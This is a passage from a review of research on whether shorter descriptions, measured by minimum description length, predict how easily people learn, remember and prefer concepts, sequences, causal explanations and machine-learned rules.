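If researchers choose a language to fit the difficulty people have with different concepts, it will predict that difficulty. For example, they can leave out or include XOR depending on whether people find Type VI difficult or easy. The length-based learner also assumes that people prefer short descriptions, so inferring a language with it cannot by itself show that they do.

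Having many adjustable parameters doesn't guarantee a good fit. The NAND language had almost as many as the best language (24 against 27) and still did clearly worse. The scores also come from responses that the researchers didn't use for fitting. Nobody could do the same concept twice, so for each concept these responses came from different people, who saw different examples. The fitted parameters can therefore be used to predict how new people will respond to new examples of the same 108 concepts. The result doesn't show that they would predict the difficulty of a new concept, which is what someone comparing two new explanations would need.

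Goodman and colleagues avoided most of the circularity by fixing their grammar without fitting it to people's answers. But they applied it mainly to well-known experiments whose results they already had, and they reported the best of eight values of b.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (November 2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, analysed people's mistakes on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The coding language was a programming language designed to express the correct solutions. For each wrong answer, a language model suggested small edits to the correct program, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that answer. They found such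 programs for 49% of the wrong answers they examined.

On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs that matched people's wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct programs. The procedure could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened programs by only 5%. The 14-percentage-point difference suggests that people who get a puzzle wrong tend to use a rule that is too simple. Nobody had adjusted the language to produce this result. But only 23% of the matched answers came from programs that reproduced even one of the examples the person had seen, so most of these errors don't seem to come from choosing the shortest rule that fits the evidence.

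Tano and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they tried to change the language people think in and then predict the effect on learning new concepts. They randomly divided 44 people into two groups. One group practised on three concepts that have short descriptions only if the language includes XOR, such as "exactly one of the two lights is on". The other practised on three concepts that use ordinary "or". Both groups then learned the same two new concepts. Description length here counts operations as well as feature mentions.

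| Test concept | Length without XOR | Length with XOR | Time after XOR practice | Time after "or" practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and (B XOR C) | 9 | 5 | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| A and (B or C) | 5 | 5 | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

The first row is what one would expect if practice had made XOR a basic operation for that group. A single fixed language cannot explain the result, because it gives each concept the same length for everyone. Counting symbols doesn't explain the second row, because the concept has the same number of symbols in both languages but took the XOR group almost twice as long. Measuring length in bits can explain it, because the probabilities of the operations must add up to one, so giving XOR a shorter code makes the code for "or" longer. A simpler explanation is that people first tried the kind of rule they had just been practising, and the experiment can't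 distinguish that habit from a change in their language.

Whichever explanation is correct, the same formula was easy for one group and hard for the other after a few minutes of practice. A language inferred from one group may therefore be wrong for a group with different training. To predict which explanation a reader will find easier, a researcher has to know what that reader has already learned.

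## Sequences, shapes and spoken descriptions, 2012–2023

Description length has worked best for predicting memory for simple sequences, such as digits, tones and lights moving around a ring. In the most successful of these experiments, researchers took their coding language from earlier work on different material, which left them little room to fit it to the new results.

### Digits that come in runs

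In 1956 George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items. Many later studies put it at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit. That definition is hard to test because it doesn't determine how many chunks a list contains. Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's magic about magic numbers?*, defined a chunk more precisely, as a unit in the most compressed code for the list.

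People tried to recall lists of digits containing runs of varying length that rose or fell by a constant step, such as 1234 or 7531. How much they could recall depended on the list's length after compression. The limit was about three or four distinct runs, equivalent to about seven digits in a list with a typical amount of pattern. A single limit on compressed length can therefore account for both earlier estimates of memory capacity, about seven items and about four.

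Their measure of a list's complexity adds up log₂(1 + L) over all its runs, where L is the number of digits in a run. The list 12347531 has two runs of four, so its complexity is 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.6. Eight digits that formed no runs would have a complexity of 8 × log₂ 2, or 8. A long run adds more complexity than a short one, but much less than its digits would add separately.

*Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory* reports a similar result from the electronic game Simon, in which players repeat a series of coloured lights. The share of series that players got right fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.86. This correlation is between averages for each age group at each level of complexity, so it overstates how well complexity predicts any single attempt.

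These correlations don't show that people store the compressed version. If people did, turning part of a list into chunks would free space for the rest, and they would remember every item better. Alternatively, familiar groups might help only at recall, when people use what they know to reconstruct a half-forgotten group. The other items would then gain little or nothing. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* compared the two accounts using lists that mixed single words and multiword chunks, and two recognition experiments strongly supported reconstruction. However, according to the paper, an earlier study with a different recall task gave convincing evidence of compression. Runs of digits may also work differently from word pairs, since a person can regenerate 7531 from its first digit, its step and its length.

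### Eight points on a ring

In *The language of geometry*, Marie Amalric and colleagues (2017) designed a language for richer patterns. It describes paths a light takes around the eight corners of a regular octagon. The basic moves are staying put, going one or two corners in either direction, reflecting across one of four axes, and jumping to the opposite corner. The language can also repeat a group of moves, with or without a change of starting point.

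Number the corners 0 to 7 clockwise, and suppose the light visits 0, 2, 4, 6 and then 1, 3, 5, 7. This path draws two squares, and the language can write it as

((+2)⁴)²⟨+1⟩.

The inner brackets draw a square in steps of two corners. The outer brackets draw it twice, and ⟨+1⟩ shifts the start by one corner the second time. The published complexities correspond to two units for the starting point, two for each move and one for each digit in a repeat count. The two squares need a starting point, two moves and two digits, or 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 units. An irregular path with nothing to repeat needs a starting point and seven moves, or 2 + 14 = 16 units.

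In the experiment, 23 college-educated French adults saw the first two positions of a path and clicked where they thought the light would go next. After a mistake, the path replayed from the beginning with the correction. Two other groups did a simpler version: 24 French preschoolers aged five or six, and 20 Munduruku, members of an Amazonian people with little access to schooling. Fourteen of the Munduruku were aged 10 to 14. The table gives the share of wrong guesses for most of the paths. Because the versions differed, comparing paths within a column is more informative than comparing groups.

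| Path | Complexity | French adults | French preschoolers | Munduruku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once around the ring | 5 | 2.5% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Four parallel segments | 7 | 15% | 50% | 12% |
| Four diagonals | 7 | 27% | 73% | 59% |
| Two crosses | 7 | 27.5% | 81% | 78% |
| Two arcs | 8 | 15% | 39% | 17% |
| Two squares | 8 | 23.5% | 53% | 27% |
| Two rectangles | 10 | 38% | 79% | 53% |
| Irregular | 16 | 59.5% | 80% | 78% |

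For the French adults, the rank correlation between complexity and errors averaged 0.75. It was only 0.51 when complexity was measured in a language without reflections, and 0.60 when the average distance the light jumped was used instead of complexity. But the 0.75 correlation depends heavily on the easiest and hardest paths. Among the five paths in the table with a complexity of 7 or 8, adults made slightly fewer errors on the two with the longer descriptions.

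The timing of the errors is better evidence. In the two-arcs path, the light moves through four neighbouring corners and then starts a mirror image of that arc. At the fifth position 91% of adults guessed wrong, mostly because they expected the light to carry on around the ring, which is the simplest continuation. Amalric and colleagues simulated a learner that predicts each position from the shortest description of the path so far. The simulation had one adjustable parameter, for noise, and reproduced the points where adults' errors peaked. It also fitted better than a model with eight parameters, which assumed a constant level of performance for each path. But at some of these points, a person who repeated the previous move would make the same mistake.

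The full language fitted the other two groups, the children and the Munduruku, badly. The four-diagonals and two-crosses paths each have a complexity of only 7, but the children did about as badly on them as on an irregular path. Both paths use the jump to the opposite corner. The researchers therefore assumed that people could use this jump and nested repetition (repetitions inside repetitions) only some of the time. The best fit for the children made the jump available 18% of the time and nested repetition 14% of the time. For the Munduruku, the figures were 26% and 54%, and a model that restricted only the jump fitted almost as well.

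So the same path can have a short description for one group and a long one for another. But the researchers chose these restrictions after seeing the errors, which risks circularity, as fitting any language to behaviour does. The children also couldn't remember an irregular path of only four corners. They may have failed on the nested paths because they lost track of where the light had been, even if their mental language could express the pattern.

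### High and low tones

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, put the same language to a harder test by applying it to sounds. Their sequences contain only two tones, A and B, so the language needs only two moves, "stay" (written +0) and "change" (written b), along with repetition. The complexity of a sequence is a weighted sum for its shortest formula, and the published values correspond to

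C = 2 × (number of moves) + (number of digits in the repeat counts).

Take the 16-tone sequence AABBAABBAABBAABB. Two equal tones are (+0)². Playing such a pair eight times, with a change of tone each time, gives

((+0)²)⁸⟨b⟩.

The formula contains two moves, +0 and b, and two digits, 2 and 8, so C = 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Sixteen separate moves would come to 32. Repetition adds little to C in this language, but unlike in structural information theory, it does add something, because a repeat count of 10 or more needs a second digit.

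The sequence that alternates A and B throughout, the one made of blocks of four, and the one with eight As followed by eight Bs also have a complexity of 6. The theory therefore predicts that all four sequences are equally easy, although the tone changes 15 times in the alternating sequence and only once in the last. The data supported this risky prediction.

In the first experiment, 28 people learned ten sequences, one per session. They heard each sequence eight times, then 36 more times. Half of the later presentations contained one wrong tone, and people pressed a key as soon as they noticed it. Usually the wrong tone was an A in place of a B or the reverse, which a listener can detect only by knowing the sequence. The researchers combined speed and errors into one score, measured in milliseconds. Across the ten sequences, complexity correlated at 0.98 with this score and at 0.94 with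 people's ratings of how complex the sequences sounded. For the most complex sequences, people caught as few as 41% of the swapped tones.

Sometimes the wrong tone was a third one that was not part of the sequence, so people could notice it without remembering the pattern. Each unit of complexity then added only about 5 milliseconds to the score, compared with 51 for swapped tones. Most of the effect therefore depends on how well people know the sequence. The rest may arise because following a complex sequence takes attention away from the search for wrong tones.

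Listeners notice a wrong tone sooner when it breaks a common transition, which makes it more surprising. But learning only how often each tone follows the other can't explain why they find AABBAABB… easy. In that sequence, each tone is followed about equally often by itself and by the other tone, so transitions alone don't help predict the next one. Planton and colleagues tested how much adding complexity improves the fit of a statistical model that already includes this surprise. The last column of the table shows the improvement, and values above 3.8 are reliable at the usual 5% level.

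| Tones in each sequence | Sequences | Added to the score per unit of complexity | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 1.4 ms | 0.1 |
| 8 | 35 | 10.8 ms | 9.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 24.2 ms | 14.4 |
| 16 | 10 | 52.2 ms | 130.9 |

Complexity adds a great deal for sequences of 16 tones and nothing for sequences of six (leaving out AAAAAA, which people can monitor without learning any pattern). This is probably because people can remember six tones as they are, and have to look for a shorter description only when sequences are longer. Complexity also varied less among the short sequences, which makes an effect harder to detect. In a fifth experiment, the effect also appeared with eight-item sequences of both tones and coloured patches, so it isn't limited to hearing.

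Planton and colleagues also compared their measure with six others on the pooled results for tones, and it predicted performance better than any of them. Mathy and Feldman's formula, applied to runs of identical tones, did poorly because it treats ABABABAB as eight separate chunks. The next best measure over the full range of lengths was change complexity, which measures how much a sequence varies within stretches of every size. Its simple correlation with the average scores was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 for Planton and colleagues' measure, but their measure did clearly better in models that allowed for surprise and for differences between people. The researchers had chosen the longer sequences to suit their theory, but their measure also did best on the shorter ones, which included every possible sequence of six tones and every sequence of eight with equal numbers of As and Bs.

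The best predictor of the pooled results was the length of the shortest description that does not split a run of identical tones. The shortest formula for ABBAAB repeats "stay, change" three times, for a complexity of 5. But it divides the sequence into AB, BA and AB, splitting the pairs BB and AA, which listeners hear as units. If those pairs must stay whole, the complexity rises to 9. People therefore seem to group identical tones first and then compress the groups, which does not always produce the shortest description.

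The second experiment, which used 12-tone sequences, also distinguished between how simple people judged a sequence to be and how well they could remember it. In this small set of sequences, the number of symmetrical stretches was the best predictor of complexity ratings, with a correlation of −0.85, but its correlation with detection scores was only −0.44. For the language, both correlations were about 0.6.

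### Looking for compression in the brain

The restriction on splitting runs was added after the data showed a problem, so it needed a new test. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, applied the restricted measure to ten 16-tone sequences, four of them new. The measure accounted for 95% of the variation between sequences in how well people told wrong tones from right ones, and for 85% of the variation in response times.

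The study mainly tested three predictions about brain activity. Activity should rise with complexity while people learn a sequence, because a longer description takes more work to build and hold. The response to a wrong tone should fall with complexity, because people have weaker expectations about a sequence they know less well. Activity should level off or drop for a sequence with almost no pattern, because the compressing system has nothing to hold. The researchers scanned 23 people with functional MRI, which locates activity precisely, and recorded 19 others with magnetoencephalography, which tracks it by the millisecond.

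In the MRI data, activity during learning rose with complexity in all nine regions the researchers examined closely, though in seven it levelled off or fell for the most complex sequences. The response to wrong tones decreased with complexity in all nine regions, but the decrease was reliable in four when the analysis included only the wrong tones people had noticed. Magnetic recordings of people who only listened showed the same two opposite trends, which remained after the researchers controlled for transition probabilities.

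The sequence AABBABABAABBABAB gave particularly direct evidence of nesting. It consists of two pairs followed by four alternating tones, with the whole group played twice. Listeners' brains responded to a change of tone halfway through, where the pattern called for a pair, and to a repeated tone a second later, where it called for an alternation. A listener who only tracked how often one tone follows another would have the same expectations in both places.

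The researchers identified seven brain regions in each person that respond to mental arithmetic and seven that respond to sentences. Activity rose with the complexity of the tone patterns in all seven arithmetic regions but in only one of the sentence regions. This is some indication that people encode tone patterns in something closer to arithmetic than to English. If they do, the number of English words in a description may be a poor measure of its length in the mind.

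The scans add less support for the simplicity principle than the behaviour does. Harder sequences should produce more activity in the regions that process them, whatever makes them hard, so any measure that predicts difficulty well will also tend to predict this activity. The levelling-off of activity is more informative, because the same people kept getting worse at detecting wrong tones as complexity rose. Past a certain point, they seem to have stopped building a fuller description, even though the task required one.

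### Descriptions in people's own words

Researchers can also measure description length by asking people to describe what they see, instead of inventing a formal language. In an early example recounted by Planton and colleagues, Glanzer and Clark showed people rows of eight symbols in two colours. The rows were short enough to describe easily in full, and the more words people used to describe a row, the less accurately they reproduced it.

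Sun and Firestone (2021), in *Seeing and Speaking*, tried the same idea with material that ranged from very simple to hopelessly complex. People recorded spoken descriptions on their home computers, software transcribed them, and the researchers counted the words. The three experiments yielded 11,054 usable clips:

- The first used 160 smooth-edged shapes with between 3 and 34 sides. The measure of complexity was how much a line through the middle of each part of the shape twists and branches. People used 41 words on average.
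- The second used grids of 36 dots in six shades of blue, from neat stripes of colour to a complete shuffle. People used 35 words on average.
- The third used a red disc that moved across the screen and changed direction between one and 20 times. People used 22 words on average.

In all three experiments, the number of words people used rose with complexity and then fell, so the longest descriptions went to items of intermediate complexity. If people had described everything in full, the number would have kept rising. A rise-and-fall curve explained 41% of the variation in word count between shapes, 56% between grids and 17% between the disc's paths. A stricter test, which fits one straight line to the rise and another to the fall, confirmed both for the shapes and the grids, but only the fall for the moving disc.

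Some people may have given up on the hardest items, but people's wording also changed. Words such as "random", "irregular", "crazy" and "weird" became more common as complexity rose, with correlations of 0.42 for the shapes, 0.76 for the grids and 0.59 for the disc. Sun and Firestone interpret this as lossy compression, in which a description keeps the general character of a thing and discards the details. They quote a 1972 prediction by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that random-looking sequences would have the longest verbal descriptions, but the opposite happened for the most random items in these experiments.

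The two parts of an MDL description give an estimate of what such a speaker leaves out. Calling a grid "random blue dots" states a model, H, in three words. To reproduce the grid, a listener needs L(D|H) more bits to pick out this arrangement from all those the model allows. Six dots in each of six shades can fill the grid in about 2⁸¹ ways, so the missing part is up to 81 bits long. The neat stripes need almost no extra bits. The shuffled grid's spoken description is therefore short only because the speaker leaves out most of what a full one would contain.

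In the experiment with shapes, people said less about the most complex ones even though the instructions suggested that a description should allow someone else to draw the shape. The study didn't test whether anyone could draw the shapes from these descriptions.

As complexity increased, memory for tones got steadily worse, while spoken descriptions eventually got shorter. The two tasks require people to keep different information. A listener who remembers only that a sequence sounded random can't tell when an A has replaced a B, but a speaker can call a grid random and fully complete the task. How much an explanation can leave out likewise depends on what the reader has to do with it. If a machine-learning system is explained with the short sentence "It weighs many factors in a complicated way", a reader will understand it immediately, but it won't help them predict any of the system's outputs.

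## Which explanations people prefer, 2007–2026

Many studies that compare simple and complex explanations measure only which ones people prefer. This is weaker evidence of understanding than a comprehension test, because people can prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to how easily they can apply it. For example, it may seem more thorough or more likely to be true.

### One disease or two

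*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) counted an explanation as simpler if it involved fewer causes. Students read about Treda, an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

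Of the students who chose the one-disease explanation, 39% said that one disease was more likely than two. They would be right if the diseases were about equally common and fairly rare. If each affects one alien in 15, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, only one alien in 225 has any particular pair. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, giving each student one of eight sets of numbers. The table shows four of these sets, with the number of aliens expected to have both of the last two diseases under the same assumption of independence.

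| Aliens with Tritchet's | Aliens with Morad's, Humel | Expected to have both | Bits to name Tritchet's | Bits to name the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50 | 3 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 197, 190 | 50 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 268, 280 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 610, 620 | 504 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Across all eight sets, 71% of students chose the single disease. The share fell as the pair became more probable, but more than a third still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as probable. Lombrozo estimated that the students behaved as if one cause started with an advantage of about four to one (95% confidence interval, 2.3 to 6), so the pair had to be about four times as probable before the group would split evenly.

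An explanation with fewer causes can take more bits to describe. The last two columns of the table give the length of each explanation in an efficient code based on the frequencies, where naming a disease that a share p of aliens have takes −log₂ p bits. Both explanations make the symptoms certain, so L(D|H) is zero and only the names add length. In the bottom row, the explanation with two causes is 3.3 bits shorter than the one with one cause, so the students who chose the single disease chose the longer description. A four-to-one advantage for the single disease is equivalent to adding two bits for the second cause. The frequencies don't justify those extra bits, and a code that included them would be fitted to the students' choices. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists Kolmogorov complexity as one of several formal definitions of simplicity, but experiments on causal explanation mostly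 use a count of causes because it is easy to apply.

The students seem to have used that count to guess what was true. About half justified their choice by its probability, whichever explanation they chose. When researchers state the probability of having both diseases outright, the preference for one cause shrinks or disappears. Lombrozo describes a 1994 study by Lagnado in which 20 computer science graduate students were told that probability, and none chose the single disease when it was less probable. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* likewise reports that simplicity had little or no effect on people's estimates, and suggests the same reason.

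The guess can also distort memory. In Lombrozo's third experiment, students watched a series of aliens being tested for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

These preferences don't involve difficulty in understanding. "Treda has Morad's disease and a Humel infection" is about as easy to understand as "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome", and a student who rejects the first still understands it.

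### Answers from Reddit

Outside the laboratory, people usually judge explanations without a list of possible causes to choose from. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues collected 24 answers to eight questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Each of 235 people read one answer and rated its quality and 20 other attributes. Answers that seemed more complex got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.49), although the researchers had expected lower ones. Quality ratings also rose with the number of words (0.60) and with the number of separate causes at the start of the causal story (0.64).

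Real answers differ in many ways at once, and 24 is a small sample. Word count no longer reliably predicted quality once the analysis controlled for how well written an answer seemed. So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 90 people read answers to six questions. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) quotes one of the questions, about why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer said that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. A second said that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third joined the other two. Of the 90 people, 75 gave the joined answers higher average ratings than the separate ones, and no joined answer scored below either of its parts.

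People therefore preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. But the joined answer also contains more information than either part, so the result doesn't show that people prefer length when two explanations are equally complete. Zemla and colleagues suggest that extra causes make an outcome seem inevitable. In the alien task, a disease always produces its symptoms, so adding a second disease to Tritchet's syndrome makes the symptoms no more certain. China's population is different because no single cause determines what will happen to it.

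Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe a similar conflict, in which simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability but often account for the data less well. These are the two terms of MDL again, since a second cause increases L(H) but may reduce L(D|H) by more. People who prefer explanations with several causes could therefore still be minimising the total description length, although nobody computed it for the Reddit answers.

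The raters also seem to have taken the stated causes for granted. One answer about China said that the death rate had declined, when it had risen slightly since the policy began. People rating an answer on Reddit can assume that all the causes it gives are real, which people diagnosing an alien have to work out for themselves.

### Should an explanation be as complex as the event?

Lim and Oppenheimer tried to reconcile the two sets of results with the complexity-matching hypothesis, that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. Under this hypothesis, people want a simple explanation for an alien's two symptoms, because that event is simple, and a complex explanation for the population of China.

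They first reanalysed the data from Zemla and colleagues' second experiment (details in Lim, 2018, *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*). Thirty new participants rated the complexity of the experiment's six questions and found "Why are cancer rates increasing?" the most complex. The original participants had also said that a good answer to this question would need more detail and more reasons than the others.

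Four experiments followed, using invented stories about a university, a company, a baseball team and an employee. In the first three, the simple version of each story gave one detail and the complex version gave three. For example, the university entered a national top twenty in both versions, and in the complex one it also admitted a strong class and found jobs or graduate-school places for most of its graduates. In the fourth experiment, every story had two details, which pointed the same way in the simple version and in opposite ways in the complex one.

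| People | Measure | Complex event | Simple event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | How complex a satisfying explanation would be, from 1 to 9 | 5.59 | 4.95 |
| 201 | Complexity of the explanations people wrote, from 1 to 10 | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| 523 | Gain in satisfaction for each extra point of complexity | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 253 | How complex a satisfying explanation would be, from 1 to 9 | 5.67 | 5.15 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, and the last experiment shows that they don't depend on the complex story being longer. But only the third experiment asked people to judge actual explanations, and its results went partly against the hypothesis. For simple events, satisfaction rose as explanations became more complex, though more slowly than for complex events. Lim had predicted that it would fall. Lim and Oppenheimer call this "modest support" and suggest that people have a general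 liking for complexity as well as the preference for a match.

Complexity also means something different here from what it meant for the aliens. In the second experiment, people wrote about 31 words for a complex event and 26 for a simple one, but they named almost the same number of causes, 1.29 against 1.26. The explanations that raters found more complex mostly elaborated on the same one or two causes. Lombrozo's students, by contrast, chose between one cause and two, with no elaboration of either. A general liking for elaboration is therefore compatible with a preference for fewer causes, and matching may not be needed to reconcile them. (Lim and Oppenheimer also summarise Lombrozo's result as showing that people changed their preference only when the complex explanation was at least ten times as probable. By that point most of the students had already switched.)

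The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. Their preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as in the alien task. It was modest when either one cause or two together could produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

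People sometimes prefer a shorter list of causes to a longer one. In the first experiment of *Plural Causes*, participants preferred explanations that mentioned the most causes, but in the second, participants sometimes judged an explanation that named events A and B better than one that named A, B and C. A longer list reports more of what happened, but it can mislead people about which events the outcome depended on.

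### Rules learned by machines

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, studied preferences among rules produced by learning algorithms. They distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which researchers often treat as the same property. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Measuring comprehensibility in this sense requires a performance test, while plausibility is a kind of preference. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days would be easy to apply, but few people would accept it.

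The researchers collected 2,958 plausibility judgements from 390 people in five online experiments. The first experiment, which accounted for 1,002 of the judgements, examined rule length. People compared a shorter rule with a longer one that covered the same or nearly the same number of cases, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In one pair, about edible mushrooms, the shorter rule had a single condition, on smell, while the longer one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print. The researchers chose topics where people could understand a rule but couldn't reliably tell whether it was true.

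| What the rules predict | Rule pairs | Judgements | Correlation of extra length with preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Whether a film has good ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule. Only the values for cities and mushrooms are statistically reliable. People showed no preference for shorter rules in any of the four domains.

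This is a fairer comparison of lengths than the one with the answers about China, because the two rules in each pair performed about equally well. The number of conditions is also a description length that anyone can count in advance. But the strongest result rests on only ten pairs of mushroom rules, and the correlations leave much of the variation unexplained.

Earlier studies had similar results. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 report by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students judged larger models more comprehensible for labour agreements, which they knew something about, and smaller models more comprehensible for contact lenses, which they knew little about. The students only gave opinions, so performance tests with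 rule sets would be needed to show whether they were right.

### Good and bad reasons for liking a longer rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest several biases that could make longer rules seem more plausible. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda. Similarly, a rule with more conditions may seem to fit a poisonous mushroom better.

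The parallel isn't exact, because adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make the rule right more often. "If the mushroom has broad gills and a brown spore print, it is edible" may well be more reliable than the same rule without the spore print, so someone who prefers the longer rule hasn't necessarily made a mistake in logic.

People may also misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to everyone in either group, and someone who reads a rule that way will think that each extra condition lets in more cases. In a second experiment, people therefore had to pass test questions in which one of the rules contained conditions that could not both be true. Among those who passed, the correlation for cities fell from 0.20 to −0.03, while the one for mushrooms fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. Misreading could therefore explain the preference for cities but not for mushrooms.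 Some of the drop may also come from excluding more people, since 31% failed the quiz about cities and 44% the quiz about mushrooms, up from 11% and 13%.

A third suggestion is that people neglect sample size. One pair of rules about films illustrates this:

- English-language films are bad. This holds for 518 of the 995 films it covers, or 52%.
- English-language films released in 2010 are bad. This holds for 29 of 55, or 53%.

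With only 55 films, chance could easily move the second percentage by seven points, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful. Yet when people saw such figures, their preferences correlated with the percentage (τ = 0.24) but not with the number of films (τ = −0.08). Longer rules tend to have higher percentages and cover fewer cases, so showing these figures would favour them. That can't explain why people preferred longer rules in the first experiment, where they saw no figures.

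The relevance of the conditions may also explain people's preferences. Other participants rated how relevant each condition seemed to the outcome. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (τ = 0.31). If one convincing condition is enough to make people favour a rule, longer rules have an advantage because they have more chances to include one. The researchers also suspected that people favour conditions they recognise, but familiarity, estimated from links between Wikipedia articles, had no reliable relation to preference.

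Longer rules can also have an advantage. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out an elephant, but it leaves out the animal's size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. A longer rule that lists these features is better for learning what elephants are like, though the trunk alone is better for sorting animals. The participants in these experiments had neither task, so their preferences don't show which kind of rule they could have used better.

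### Choosing between equally good packings

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked about understanding directly. They used a packing problem, in which a computer puts items of different sizes into bins of limited capacity and tries to pack as much as possible. Such a problem often has several equally good solutions. After solving seven problems themselves, 73 people saw pairs of equally good solutions to the same problem and said which was easier to understand. Each solution had four to six bins and seven to nine items, and was shown as a grid with a dot wherever an item went into a bin.

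The researchers had fixed their predictions in advance, after an exploratory study with 73 other people. They expected people to favour solutions that scored low on three measures:

- Distance from a greedy method. The method fills the largest bin first, always with the largest remaining item that fits, and then moves on to the next bin. The score counts the dots that one must add or remove to turn the greedy solution into the one shown.
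- Disorder of the display. The score is zero if the grid lists both bins and items by size, in either direction, and rises as the order becomes more jumbled.
- Complexity of the bins' contents. A bin scores low if its contents are probable under a model that the researchers designed to favour bins with few items that are either nearly full or nearly empty.

All three predictions held. The odds that people would choose a solution fell by 31% when it scored a standard deviation higher than the other on disorder, by 27% for distance from the greedy method, and by 21% for the contents of the bins. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking of the three effects is not firm. The three measures and a control for how closely the dots followed a diagonal together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in choices. Most people's judgements were consistent with one another, which suggests that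 the measures left out much of what guided those judgements.

The score for bin contents is the only one of the three that already has the form of a description length. For a bin with N items, relative sizes C and unused share E, it is

−[ln p(N) + ln p(C|N) + ln p(E|N)],

the same negative logarithm of a probability that gives code lengths in MDL, measured in units of about 1.44 bits. But nobody could rebuild the packing from a code of this length. With the settings used in the main study, the first term charges about 0.06 bits for each further item in a bin, whereas it takes about 3.2 bits to specify which of nine items it is.

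Distance from the greedy method could also serve as a description length for readers who know the method, because they can describe a solution as "greedy, except for these changes". A grid of six bins and nine items has 54 places where a dot could change, so each change takes a little under six bits to specify. For readers who don't know the method, the description would also have to include it. This fits Tano and colleagues' finding that a few minutes' practice can change which formulas people find easy.

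Disorder is the hardest measure to treat as a description length. A sorted list does have a shorter code than a jumbled one, because "largest first" replaces an arbitrary order that takes up to 18.5 bits to specify for nine items. But the disorder score is a rank correlation, not a count of bits, and it describes the display rather than the solution. Sorting the rows leaves the same items in the same bins and the same number of symbols on the screen, so counting nodes, words or dots would not distinguish the sorted display from the unsorted one. Yet order was associated with people's choices at least as strongly as anything else in the study.

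Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate ease of understanding from a superficial liking for tidy pictures. People decided about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference in distance from the greedy method, but this only measures how quickly they made a judgment. To test how quickly people can use a solution, the researchers propose asking them to finish a half-packed one, find an error in one, or adapt one when the requirements change.

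## How well people use machine-made rules, 2011–2024

Since 2011, several groups of researchers have given people a machine-learned model, or a hand-written imitation of one, and tested what they could do with it. These experiments measure comprehension directly, whereas the people who judged packings never had to use one. A few also compare equally faithful explanations of different lengths, which a fair test of the claim requires.

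### Tables, trees and rules

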